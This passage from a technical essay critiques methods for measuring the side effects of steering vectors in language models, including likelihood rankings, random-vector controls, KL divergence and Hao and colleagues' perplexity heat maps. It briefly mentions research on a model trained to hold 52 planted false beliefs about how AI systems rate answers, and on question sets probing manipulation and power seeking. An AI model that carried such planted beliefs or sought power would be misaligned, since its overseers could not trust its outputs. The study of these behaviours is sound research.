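The reviews gain a total of 0.031 in probability, and all other texts together lose the same amount. The differences between the classes, such as the 0.51 nats between negative and positive reviews, show the vector's intended effect.

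The researchers took the lower perplexity on all reviews as evidence that the vector had not destroyed the model's abilities in some unnoticed way. It is evidence against one kind of damage, because a vector that ruined the model's grammar would have made well-formed reviews less probable whatever their rating. Such damage may explain why perplexity rose when the vector was added in the earliest layers.

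The test doesn't show how much probability other kinds of text lost, because it included only reviews of one restaurant. In the table, everything else loses just 0.03 nats on average, but the loss may be uneven. If all of it fell on a subject with an unsteered probability of 0.04, that subject's probability would drop to 0.009. The researchers could easily have started looking for such losses by scoring the shipping sentences with the "worst" vector. They did notice that this vector was less precise than the wedding vector, because it changed the probability of neutral and positive reviews, which they counted as unrelated text, more than the wedding vector changed the probability of the shipping sentences.

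### Random vectors as a control

When every class of text becomes more probable, the word "worst" may not have mattered much, and any vector of the same length might have had a similar effect. The usual control is a random vector of that length. Turner and colleagues made one for their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20. They drew numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them at each token position to the length of the anger vector there.

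When a random vector as long as the anger vector at strength 1 was added, the model's completions looked much the same. At ten times that length, which matches the anger vector at a strength that works well, the completions changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent. The model began referring to Shrek, the male ogre of the animated films, with female pronouns.

The researchers then ran dozens of prompts through the unsteered model, the model with the anger vector and the model with the random vector. They computed KL(p0||ps) for the next token after each prompt. The anger vector produced the smaller divergence on most prompts. Turner and colleagues suggest that the anger vector affects the model's predictions in a more targeted way.

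The result shows that a vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length, but it is weaker evidence that the anger vector is targeted. A small KL divergence can come from a large change in the probabilities of a few angry words or from a slight change in all the probabilities. It could also mean that the anger vector had little effect on most of the prompts. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how much each token contributes to the divergence. The team did this for the wedding vector on a single prompt, where the token "wedding" contributed more than 30 times as much as any other.

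The choice of divergence, KL(p0||ps), may also have favoured the anger vector, because it gives little weight to words that only the steered model uses often. Suppose steering raises the probability of an insult from 0.001 to 0.05 and reduces all other tokens' probabilities in proportion. Then KL(p0||ps) is 0.046 nats, while KL(ps||p0) is 0.148 nats. A vector that made the model much more insulting could therefore have a small KL(p0||ps). Reporting both divergences would have shown whether this affected the comparison.

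Random vectors would be just as useful in the tests on sorted texts. If a random vector of the same length also raised the probability of all the reviews, the gain they share would have little to do with "worst". If it left the probability of the shipping sentences unchanged, the wedding vector's ratio of 0.994 would show mainly that adding a vector of this length has little effect on GPT-2-XL. Several random vectors would be better than one, because a single one can be unusual.

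However, vectors of equal length can do different amounts of harm. Turner and colleagues also made a vector from typed nonsense, "fdsajl; fs", and scaled it to a length similar to that of the anger vector. It disrupted the model's output, although a random vector of that length had not. Vectors made from meaningful text also differ. The model still wrote readable text with the anger vector at strength 2,000, but a vector made from a sentence about constantly discussing weddings broke the output at strength 100. The researchers do not know why, so a safe strength has to be measured for each vector.

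### Effects outside the chosen categories

All of these tests can find side effects only in the kinds of text that the researchers thought to include. Turner and colleagues found that steering made the model worse at predicting null characters, invisible codes that sometimes turn up in web text, which a list of subjects would probably have missed. They have no explanation for this side effect. They removed sequences of null characters from the OpenWebText documents before scoring them, so the ratios do not include this loss. This was reasonable, since few people want a model to write null characters, but losses on other unusual kinds of text could have gone unnoticed.

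Weddings are also an unusually easy subject to test because a list of nine words is enough to find related documents. It is much harder to decide which existing texts are related to a vector meant to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power. To look for negative effects more thoroughly, Hao and colleagues tested the French-language feature on a random sample of texts, without sorting them into categories.

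## Ranking texts by their change and reading both ends

With an unsorted corpus, the researcher scores every text with and without the steering vector, ranks the texts by their likelihood change D(x), and then reads those at the top and bottom. This can reveal side effects that nobody had thought of, such as a drop in the likelihood of Dutch news.

Hao and colleagues expected steering to change the likelihood of a few texts a lot and leave that of most others roughly unchanged. They also expected most of the large changes to make sense given the texts used to make the vector. If both expectations hold, someone can learn most of what a vector does by reading a few dozen texts. If steering instead changes the likelihood of every text slightly, the texts that changed most are a poor guide to what the vector does, because most of the total change is in texts that nobody reads.

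### A French feature and a Dutch text

Hao and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They steered with a sparse autoencoder feature related to French and scored a random subset of the Pile, a collection of mostly English web pages, books, papers and code. Loss fell the most on a French page about whether to write "pas de souci" or "pas de soucis" ("no worries"), and rose the most on a Dutch news item about the footballer Stefano Denswil at a sports gala in Amsterdam.

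The researchers do not report the number of texts, the layer, the steering strength, the size of either change, or any other text in the ranking. Without the rest of the ranking, readers can't check the researchers' main expectation, that most texts would barely change.

The French text is better evidence than the Dutch one because anyone would have predicted a French text at the top from a French feature. If 1% of the texts were in French, a ranking unrelated to language would put one at the top only 1% of the time, so even this single text is fair evidence that the feature makes some French text more probable. Nobody had predicted Dutch at the bottom, and a German text, a Polish text or a page of code would have looked just as interesting there, so something interesting was likely to come last by chance. The Dutch text is a good reason to test more Dutch texts, but it can't establish a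 side effect on its own.

Another possible explanation for the Dutch text is that a small model trained mostly on English predicts Dutch less well, so its predictions for Dutch may shift more under any disturbance. Texts in less familiar languages would then appear at both ends of the ranking for any vector. Repeating the ranking with a random vector of the same length could show whether this happens.

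Even the French text doesn't show exactly what became more probable. Its opening lines contain "pas de souci" or its plural four times, so much of the gain could come from that one phrase. The page is also about the French language, so a feature that responds to discussions of French spelling might put it at the top too.

### The same reading for single tokens

Turner and colleagues earlier ranked tokens in a similar way. They wanted to know whether their wedding vector lowered perplexity by making relevant words more probable or in some spurious way. They took 500 documents from their OpenWebText sample, with about 500,000 tokens in total (29,000 distinct), and recorded each token's log-probability with and without the vector. They then averaged the change in log-probability for each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times.

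Most of the averages roughly followed a normal distribution, but the tails were heavier, and the positive tail was much heavier than the negative one. The table lists some of the tokens at both ends. The unsteered probabilities are calculated from average log-probabilities, so they are geometric means rather than ordinary averages.

| Token | Average change, nats | Probability multiplied by | Unsteered probability |
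|---|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.623 | 5.1 | 0.0013 |
| br | +1.139 | 3.1 | 0.0016 |
| wedding | +1.027 | 2.8 | 0.010 |
| OG | +0.868 | 2.4 | 0.000013 |
| 08 | +0.705 | 2.0 | 0.000021 |
| dating | +0.601 | 1.8 | 0.0010 |
| Russian | −0.212 | 0.81 | 0.0060 |
| ● (bullet) | −0.323 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BP | −0.347 | 0.71 | 0.00037 |
| Image | −0.370 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The vector raised the probability of relevant words. "Bride" became about five times as probable, and most of the other tokens near the top of the ranking also concern weddings, including "br", which is probably the start of words such as "bridal".

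"OG" and "08" don't fit the wedding theme. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the model represents them in superposition with wedding words. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap and steering along one also affects others. This is possible, but the two tokens also have by far the lowest unsteered probabilities in the list. The model gave "OG" a typical probability of 1 in 80,000 where it occurred. Steering more than doubled that, but the increase was only about 0.00002, compared with about 0.005 for "bride". It is also unclear how many documents the two tokens came from, since the threshold of 20 counts occurrences and a single page that repeats "OG" could supply all of them.

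Turner and colleagues found smaller changes and no obvious theme at the bottom of the ranking. Chance alone could produce a tail like this. Suppose the change at a single occurrence of a token typically varies by 0.5 nats for reasons unrelated to weddings. An average over 21 occurrences then varies by about 0.11 nats, and the lowest of 1,000 such averages would be around −0.35. The actual spread may be different, but "Image" at −0.370 is close to what chance would produce, while "bride" at +1.623 is far outside that range.

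A reader can usually find some theme in ten tokens picked from thousands, so any such theme needs a test on other documents. For example, the bottom ten here include "BP", "Apple", "journalists", "defense" and "Russian", which suggest news reports, and a wedding vector might plausibly make news text less probable.

The size of a change in log-probability can also be misleading. The bullet is only fourth from the bottom, but its typical probability fell from 0.82 to 0.59. No wedding word in the ranking gained more than about 0.02 in probability. If steering makes the model less sure that a list will continue, readers might notice this more easily than a change in the probability of "BP".

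The token ranking also misses some changes. It could not include the runs of null characters, because the team had removed them from the documents. Anyone who cleans a corpus before ranking should score the removed material separately. The threshold also excludes rare tokens, and averaging over contexts can hide opposite changes. The word "ring" might become more probable in a text about jewellery and less probable in one about telephones, so its average change would be zero. A ranking of whole texts could find both changes.

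### What a large rise or fall can mean

The table lists the main reasons a text can appear at either end of a ranking, with a result that would support each.

| Change | Possible reading | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Intended topic | The gain comes from words on the topic, and other texts on the topic gain too |
| Rise | Correlated topic | The text still gains after someone replaces the words on the intended topic |
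| Rise | Format or language | The gain survives a change of subject but not a change of format or language |
| Rise | One repeated token | A single token accounts for most of the gain |
| Fall | Competing alternative | The steered model puts the lost probability on words related to the vector |
| Fall | Lost ability | Texts that need the same ability lose with the vector and with its reverse |
| Fall | Lower confidence everywhere | Most texts lose, especially those the unsteered model predicted best |

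The wedding vector raised a correlated topic, dating. The word "dating" was not among the nine words the team used to find wedding documents, and it presumably rose because people write about dating and marriage in the same places.

The clearest example of a change in format comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by further training. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared a model with a version fine-tuned on invented facts about baking cakes and about comments in computer code. They ran both models on text and grouped the tokens that tended to gain together. One group contained words about cakes in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", because the training documents had headings in capitals and the model had learned this format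 along with the facts. A steering vector made from a few contrasting prompts could capture a feature of their layout in the same way.

Falls are harder to read because a text can lose probability to other texts without any damage to the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out how this competition develops as the steering gets stronger. They analyse a simplified language model in which every concept is a separate group of tokens. Steering with strength α adds α · m(z) to the raw score of each token z, where m(z) is a fixed number that depends on the token and the vector. The steered probability of the token is then

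ps(z) = p0(z) · exp(α · m(z)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. As α increases, the log-probability of a token changes at the rate

m(z) − (average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities)

A token therefore gains probability as long as its m is above the average. But the average rises with α, because probability keeps moving to the tokens with the highest m, so a token with a middling m gains at first and then loses. In this invented example, m is 3 for "bride", 1 for "party" and 0 for "report".

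| Strength | bride | party | report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The probability of "party" doubles at strength 1 and falls to less than a quarter of its original value at strength 3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens within it, and they checked their predictions on eleven language models. They assume that each token belongs to only one concept, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but the competition between tokens doesn't depend on this assumption.

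The same text can therefore rank near the top at one strength and near the bottom at another, so it matters that the strength is missing from the French experiment. If the French feature partly encodes "a language other than English", Dutch might become more probable under weak steering but less probable under strong steering. Ranking the corpus at two or three strengths would reveal such reversals with little extra work.

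Some drops in probability don't fit any of these explanations. Braun notes that steering backfires on some inputs, so a wedding text near the bottom of the ranking doesn't necessarily mean the code has a mistake.

### Finding the tokens behind a change

The test that takes the least work is to look at the likelihood change token by token. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) introduces a useful summary for a related problem, comparing two prompts under one model. It takes the absolute difference in perplexity at each token and divides it by the sum of these differences to get each token's share of the total. The same calculation works for one text under two models, with log-probabilities in place of perplexities. In the earlier example, "They married in June", the word "married" has a share of 94%.

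For the French page, this calculation would show how much of the gain came from "pas de souci". For the Dutch item, the position of the losses matters more. If most of the loss is in the first few words, the steered model probably gave French words too much probability until the language became clear. If the losses continue at the same rate to the last line, the model has probably become worse at predicting Dutch.

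The breakdown covers only the tokens in the text, so it can't identify the words that gained the lost probability. Finding those words requires saving the probabilities of other tokens too. Kocher and colleagues do this for fine-tuned models. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, they list the 100 tokens whose raw scores rose the most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. If French words led this count on the Dutch texts, the likely explanation would be that the Dutch words lost probability to French ones.

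Their results also show how much the choice of corpus matters. They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems rate answers. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, with words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" pointing to particular ones. Colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours concerned answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A steering vector could similarly have side effects that a ranking of mostly English web pages would miss.

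### Changing one property at a time

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single property. If steering changes their likelihoods by very different amounts, the property matters. To separate topic from format, one could rewrite a wedding announcement as a funeral announcement with the same layout, and as plain prose about the same wedding. If the funeral announcement gains almost as much as the original, the vector probably favours announcements.

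Translations make good pairs for comparing languages. The Pile includes European Parliament proceedings translated into many languages, so one could score the same speeches in Dutch, German, Italian and English under the French feature. If only the Dutch version became less probable, that would be a surprising and specific side effect. Similar drops in German and Italian would suggest that the feature makes other languages less probable in general. The translations differ in length, so it would be better to compare changes per byte than total changes.

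A rewritten text may be clumsier than the original, and the two models may respond differently to clumsiness. Using several rewrites of each text makes it easier to separate the effect of the property from the effect of a particular wording.

### Comparing the change with the unsteered NLL

No probability can exceed 1, so log ps(x) is never above zero. It follows that

D(x) ≤ −log p0(x)

A text can gain at most its unsteered NLL, but it can lose any amount. The bullet in the wedding experiment had an average log-probability of −0.201, so it could gain at most 0.201 nats on average, while "OG" could have gained up to 11.3. Predictable texts are therefore more likely to end up at the bottom of a ranking, and surprising ones can gain more.

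If steering makes a model less confident in general, the effect is strongest at these two extremes, where well-predicted tokens lose probability and very unlikely tokens gain some. The bullet, "OG" and "08" all fit this pattern, which might explain them without any link to weddings. "BP" counts against it, because the unsteered model typically gave it about 1 chance in 2,700 and steering lowered that further. One way to test this is to compare each token with others of similar unsteered probability. If most tokens near 1 in 80,000 gained about 0.9 nats, "OG" would need no special explanation. The same comparison works for whole texts of similar length and unsteered NLL.

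Severe general damage shows up in the whole distribution of changes. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts how many texts have each difference in NLL between two models, then samples the texts with large differences for people to read. The texts come from a search rather than a corpus. The search starts with random tokens and changes them until one of the models gives the text an NLL in a chosen low range. In a comparison of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, nearly all the texts found using one model had a higher NLL under the other. The texts with the largest differences included database entries, which were probable under GPT-2 small, and texts about media decoders, which were probable under GPT-2 medium.

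The researchers then compared GPT-2 small with a copy that had a little random noise added to its weights. The noisy copy gave a higher NLL to almost all the texts, including those found by searching with the noisy copy itself. A steering vector that produced this pattern would mostly be damaging the model. The rule that a steered model's own texts gain probability on average does not apply here, because Liu and colleagues sample evenly from all texts in the chosen range rather than in proportion to their probability.

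### Reversing the vector

Subtracting the vector instead of adding it takes one more run over the corpus. If the vector represents a choice between two concepts, reversing it should reverse the change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this from the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. Under that assumption, steering by an amount m adds a · m to the log-odds of one concept against another, where a is a constant, so changing the sign of m changes the sign of the shift. Damage from steering need not reverse, because a push in either direction moves the activations away from their normal values.

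Half the difference between the two likelihood changes measures the part of the effect that changes sign when the vector is reversed, and half their sum measures the part that does not. The figures below are invented.

| Text | D, vector added | D, vector subtracted | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch news item | −6.0 | +4.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| Page of code | −6.0 | −5.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |

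Both texts would be equally low in the original ranking. The change in the Dutch item's probability depends mostly on the vector's direction, which suggests a competing alternative. The page of code loses almost as much probability in either direction, which suggests a lost ability.

A negative half-sum can occur without damage, however. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the two changes for a token never add up to more than zero, even though that model has no abilities that steering could damage. Competition can also reduce a text's probability in both directions. If adding the French feature favours French and subtracting it favours English, Dutch may become less probable both times. The token breakdown would show whether French words gained probability in one direction and English words in the other.

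### Why the extremes look striking by chance

The texts at the top and bottom of a ranking will have large changes even when the vector has no systematic effect, because they are the most extreme of thousands. Suppose a vector doesn't favor any particular kind of text, but accidents of wording give the changes in log-likelihood a standard deviation of about 2 nats. If the changes follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the top text out of 100 will have a change of about +5 nats. The top text out of 10,000 will have a change of about +7.7 nats, which makes it about 2,200 times as probable as before, and the bottom text will have a change of about -7.7 nats. A reader who knows what the vector is for will easily find a connection to the subject, language or style of either text.

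Scoring the same text again doesn't help, because the luck comes from its particular wording. The probability of each of its hundreds of tokens changes slightly for reasons to do with names, punctuation and phrasing, and in a few texts these small changes happen to add up. Other texts on the same theme will have different chance changes. If Dutch texts lose 1 nat on average, the Dutch text at the bottom of the ranking may have lost 8, but fresh Dutch texts will average a loss of about 1.

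A theme therefore needs a test on texts that played no part in suggesting it. The simplest test is to split the corpus in half before scoring, read the extremes of one half, and write down the theme precisely enough for someone else to apply it. The researcher then compares the average change of texts in the other half that fit the theme with that of similar texts that don't. The theme should be a claim that can fail this test, such as "Dutch texts lose more than German texts of the same length" rather than "the texts at the bottom feel formal".

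### Describing the two ends with a language model

Reading hundreds of texts takes time, and people tend to settle on the first theme they notice. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) uses language models for both the reading and the checking. GPT-3 reads a few samples from two sets of texts and proposes ways in which the sets differ. A second model then checks each proposal against more texts. The method already involves a ranking, because some prompts to GPT-3 draw samples from the 5% of texts that best represent the difference, others from the top 20% and others from the whole set.

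Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, define a score for such proposals. The validity of a description h is

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over set A) − (average of T(h, x) over set B)

where T(h, x) is the judges' certainty, from 0 to 1, that the description is true of text x. If "mentions money" is true of 40% of the texts at the bottom of a ranking and 15% of ordinary texts, its validity is 0.25. The system generates 60 proposals for each problem and keeps only those with a p-value below 0.001. The strict threshold is necessary because, with 60 proposals and the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would pass by chance. The researchers also keep half of each set away from the system, so that they can test its surviving proposals on new texts.

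It helps to tell the system what to look for. Zhong and colleagues built test problems with one obvious difference and one subtler one. For instance, one set of texts might be all in English and mostly about sport, and the other all in French and mostly about art. When told that the user was interested in topics, the system found the right answer 12% more often. The French feature might need a similar instruction. If the bottom of its ranking were full of Dutch texts, the answer "is in Dutch" would hide any subtler differences, and one would have to ask how those texts differ from other Dutch texts.

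In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a ranking. They used GPT-2 XL's activations to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, then ranked the sentences by prediction error. A language model proposed differences between the 100 worst-predicted and the 100 best-predicted sentences, and another checked the proposals on held-out sentences. The two best proposals, each with a validity of 0.25, were that the badly predicted sentences had high emotional intensity and that they had complex grammar. Eight of the top ten proposals had p-values below 0.05.

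The researchers repeated the procedure with recordings of a person listening to spoken stories. The proposals again mentioned emotional language, and the researchers regarded the themes as fundamentally similar. But only one of the top ten proposals had a p-value below 0.05, and it concerned fiction and exaggeration. The emotional themes had p-values from 0.09 to 0.20, so the second dataset gives them only weak support, even though the two lists have similar wording. Researchers studying steering vectors could make the same mistake if they compared lists of themes and overlooked the test results.

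Zhou and colleagues compared the two ends of their ranking with each other. For steering, it seems better to compare each end with texts from the middle. A difference between the top and the bottom could come from either end. Texts in unusual formats or languages might also be common at both ends, and comparing the ends with each other would then miss them.

A description can also be true but explain little. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model described how a fine-tuned model's outputs differed from the original's. One description, about harmful advice, was accurate every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of cases. The same method also found, without prompting, that the fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter, which the researchers confirmed by measuring them. In another test, the fine-tuned model had learned to assume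 that the user was a woman. The descriptions mentioned short and incomplete answers but missed this assumption. When ranking texts, it would therefore help to report what share of the extreme texts each theme covers and to read some that no theme covers.

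## Scoring the model's own answers when no reference exists

Web pages and news items are natural test material for a base model, which has only learned to continue such text. Most people use chat models, which developers train further to answer questions and follow requests, a stage called instruction tuning. Hao and colleagues argue that searching pretraining text for side effects makes little sense for these models. They want to know which questions a chat model answers differently after steering.

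Predictions on pretraining text are often a poor guide to how a vector affects a chat model's users. A vector could make the model's answers ruder without changing how well the model predicts a shipping report, and a change in its predictions for Dutch football news may never affect someone who asks for cooking tips in English. Pretraining text still has some use, because a large loss on Dutch news would be a good reason to ask the chat model a few questions in Dutch.

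For most models, the answers that developers trained the model to give are not public, so they can't serve as references. Meta released the weights of Llama 3, the family that Hao and colleagues steered, but not its instruction-tuning data. Some training may not use fixed answers at all. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, so even the developer may have no reference answer to many questions.

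### Using the unsteered model's answers

Hao and colleagues let the unsteered model supply the missing answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of questions.
2. Have the unsteered model answer each one, and save the answers.
3. Compute the NLL of each saved answer under the unsteered model, given its question.
4. Compute it again with the steering vector added.
5. Subtract the first NLL from the second. A positive difference means that steering made the old answer less probable.
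6. Average the differences over the question set, and repeat steps 4 to 6 for every vector.

The difference in step 5 is the likelihood change D(x) with its sign reversed. Hao and colleagues plot it as a relative change in perplexity. Suppose a saved answer has 20 tokens and steering raises its total NLL from 10 to 11 nats. The increase is 0.05 nats per token, so the perplexity rises by about 5%, and the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 2.72.

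Saved answers of this kind are called own completions. The unsteered model generates them once, and testing each new vector then takes one forward pass per answer. Because the steered model generates no text, the procedure can show that an old answer has become less probable, but not whether the answers that replaced it are better, worse or merely worded differently.

### Yes/no questions

The first question set came from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, a public collection of questions that language models wrote about personality, ethics and potentially dangerous behaviour. According to Braun's thesis, each set he used has 1,000 questions about one behaviour, with either "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B" as the possible answers. One question is whether the model would say that it will communicate its true motives clearly, even if this made its goals harder to reach, and the answer "No"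 counts as willingness to manipulate people. Hao and colleagues used the yes/no questions here and had also built their vectors from this collection.

A yes/no answer is one token long, or two if the score includes the marker that ends the answer, so the result for each question depends on one or two probabilities. The model's own answer is usually already the more probable one. If the unsteered model gives "No" a probability of 0.95, steering can raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.05 nats, but a fall to 0.5 lowers it by 0.64. Hao and colleagues note a similar ceiling in another of their tests, where a model that is honest 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 percentage points.

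A steering vector can also favour an answer for its token or position more than for its meaning. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that this bias often makes steering unreliable. Such a vector pushes the model towards "Yes", or towards "(A)", whatever the question is. Simple changes to the training data did not solve the problem.

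A vector that only makes one answer word more probable still raises the perplexity of the model's own answers, even on a balanced question set. Suppose the unsteered model answers "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, always with probability 0.9, and the vector multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 2.72 on every question. The probability of the "Yes" answers rises to 0.96, a gain of 0.07 nats in log-probability, and that of the "No" answers falls to 0.77, a loss of 0.16 nats. The average change is −0.05 nats, which raises perplexity by about 5%.

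Short answers also can't show a change in tone, length or fluency. A vector that makes long answers ramble might not change the probability of "No".

### Questions that steering should affect

For the second set, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine a harmless assistant being steered towards more of some attribute, and to list ten questions the assistant would then answer differently. These questions are separate from the 540 realistic ones that R1 wrote for their other tests. The answers are free-form, so they can show changes that yes-or-no answers would miss.

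Choosing questions this way makes sense in a search for side effects because, as Ong and colleagues point out, a side effect is visible only where the affected behaviour can appear. Their prompts therefore include borderline-harmful requests, which a model may refuse too often or too rarely. A request for a recipe would be unlikely to reveal a power-seeking tendency.

But R1's questions are a poor sample of what users ask. If R1 correctly predicts which questions the vector affects, the average change on its list will be larger than on ordinary questions. R1 also generates its questions from the attribute's name alone, so they will tend to cover the effects that anyone would expect. For example, it would be unlikely to produce a question in Dutch for a vector related to French. Adding a random sample of ordinary questions would help with both problems.

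Perplexity is hard to compare between the two sets because their answers differ in length. Suppose steering lowers the log-probability of one decisive word by 2 nats and changes nothing else. The perplexity becomes 7.4 times as high if that word is the whole answer, but rises by only 1% if it is one of 200 tokens. A cell for the free-form questions could therefore be pale even if the model's opinion has reversed, so the total change in log-probability is worth reporting for these answers as well.

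### Reading the heat maps

Hao and colleagues ran the procedure on Llama 3 8B at strength 1, for every combination of steering vector and question set. The targets included the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), political bias, and safety-related traits such as honesty and power seeking. Two heat maps show the results, with each cell's colour showing the change in perplexity for one combination.

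They report that perplexity worsened on almost all topics for the yes/no questions, and they detected no positive effects on R1's questions. They conclude that steering vectors harm the model's performance even at this low strength.

The heat map for the yes/no questions is column-centred, meaning that each column's average has been subtracted from every cell in that column. The invented figures below show the effect on relative changes in perplexity, in percent.

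| Vector | Honesty questions | Power questions | Openness questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +2 | +9 | +3 |
| Power seeking | +6 | +15 | +3 |
| Openness | +1 | +6 | +6 |
| Column average | +3 | +10 | +4 |

Every vector worsens perplexity on every question set. Subtracting the column averages gives a different picture.

| Vector | Honesty questions | Power questions | Openness questions |
|---|---|---|---|
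| Honesty | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Power seeking | +3 | +5 | −1 |
| Openness | −2 | −4 | +2 |

Six of the nine cells are now negative and could be mistaken for improvements. The centred table would be the same if all the original figures had been 20 points lower and perplexity had improved everywhere. Centring therefore hides a general worsening, so only the original figures can show that perplexity worsened on almost all topics. The heat map for R1's questions is not centred, so it would show a general worsening.

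Centring makes it easier to see which effects are selective. In the invented table, every vector strongly changes the answers to power questions, perhaps because the model was less sure of those answers. Subtracting the column average shows that the power-seeking vector changes them by 5 points more than the average vector does. If the columns were vectors and the rows were question sets, centring would instead remove each vector's average effect and show which questions it affected most.

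Oyama and colleagues also centre their data, but they lose much less by it. They use the squared differences in log-likelihood across many answers to estimate how far apart two models are. They subtract each model's average log-likelihood from its individual log-likelihoods, and prove that this removes very little when both models are close to the source of the answers. If the differences are typically 0.2 nats and average −0.02, the mean square is 0.04, and centring removes 0.0004 of it, or 1%. Hao and colleagues, however, draw a conclusion about the average itself, which centring removes.

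The sign of a cell also needs careful interpretation when a vector is tested on questions about its own target. A chat model usually says no when asked whether it wants more power, and a power-seeking vector is supposed to make that answer less probable, so higher perplexity there means the steering worked. An honesty vector should lower the perplexity of answers that were already honest, although those answers have little room to become more probable.

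### Does worse perplexity mean harm?

As the earlier derivation showed, a model's own texts become less probable on average after any change. Good and bad vectors alike should therefore produce a heat map in which nearly every cell shows worse perplexity. The number of cells doesn't strengthen the case, since the same rule applies to each of them.

Some steering vectors clearly improve a model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) added a vector at the end of every layer and trained these vectors by reinforcement learning, leaving the original weights unchanged. The model attempted each mathematics problem several times and received a reward when the correct answer appeared in a box at the end. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66% to 87%, matching the result of training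 all its weights. They also raised its accuracy on MATH, a harder set, from 33% to 49%. Part of the gain may come from learning to put the answer in the box, but the vectors did not make the model worse at mathematics.

A simple calculation shows what the own-answer test would make of this. Treat every problem as having one right and one wrong answer, with probabilities 0.66 and 0.34 before steering and 0.87 and 0.13 after it. The right answer gains 0.28 nats and the wrong one loses 0.96. Averaged over the unsteered model's answers, the change is

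0.66 · 0.28 − 0.34 · 0.96 = −0.14

Perplexity gets worse because a third of the old answers were wrong and the steered model rarely repeats them. The test can't distinguish a large improvement from a large loss, because a vector that reduced the share of right answers from 66% to about 39% would give the same average of −0.14.

Hao and colleagues' own benchmark results for Llama 3 8B also fit poorly with their conclusion. They tested vectors at strength 2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Vectors made from a single pair of examples reduced the score by 31%, but those made from five or more pairs raised it by 2% to 4%. They used only 285 MMLU questions, so the gain is about ten questions at most and may be noise. Still, it is hard to reconcile with general harm at strength 1. Llama 3 70B's score did fall by 7% or more with every vector they tried, so steering can make a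 model lose knowledge, and a benchmark can detect this.

Yang and colleagues found that some methods at low strength improved performance outside the target area compared with the unsteered model, but side effects usually grew with the intended effect. So steering often does harm, although the evidence for this comes from tests that grade the answers.

The size of the increase in perplexity is more informative than its sign. It measures how far the vector has moved the model from its previous answers, so it can be used to compare vectors. If two vectors make a model equally honest, but one raises perplexity on unrelated questions by 1% and the other by 10%, the first is the safer choice until someone has read the answers. A random vector of the same length is again a useful control.

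If steering makes the model's own answers more likely only on questions about the target, the increase is mostly the intended effect. An increase of the same size on every subject suggests a change in style or a general disturbance. One can also rank the questions by likelihood change and read those at both ends, as with web texts. It then makes sense to have the steered model answer the questions at the bottom, to see whether its new answers are better.

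### When the old answers are the right standard

Hao and colleagues aim to find the questions that a model answers more or less faithfully after steering. Faithfulness to the old answers is a reasonable standard if those answers were good. Suppose a company spends months testing a chat model and then adds a vector to make it friendlier. The company wants the model's medical advice to stay the same. Any large change in that advice is a problem, even if the new advice is no worse, because the company tested only the old advice.

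In this narrower sense, higher perplexity on the model's own answers does indicate harm, and no outside answers could measure it as directly. But the measure is misleading when the old answers were bad. Braun reports that other researchers subtracted a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and slightly improved a model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Some of the old answers presumably repeated those misconceptions, so making them less probable was an improvement. To check for side effects, researchers should therefore use only the questions that the unsteered model answered well.

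The unsteered model's good answers can become less probable without any real change in behaviour. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, the unsteered model answers "Paris" half of the time and "It's Paris" the other half, and steering changes these shares to 90% and 10%. The average likelihood change on the unsteered model's own answers is −0.51 nats, yet every answer is still correct. Counting both wordings as one answer would reduce the change to zero. Grouping texts by meaning can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

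A very small average change therefore limits how much the steering vector can have altered the answers. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats per answer, Pinsker's inequality implies that no property of the answers, such as whether they contain an insult, can become more or less frequent by more than 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for yes/no questions but rarely for long answers. A 5% rise in perplexity over 200 tokens adds up to about 10 nats, which is too large for the inequality to rule anything out, so somebody has to read the answers.

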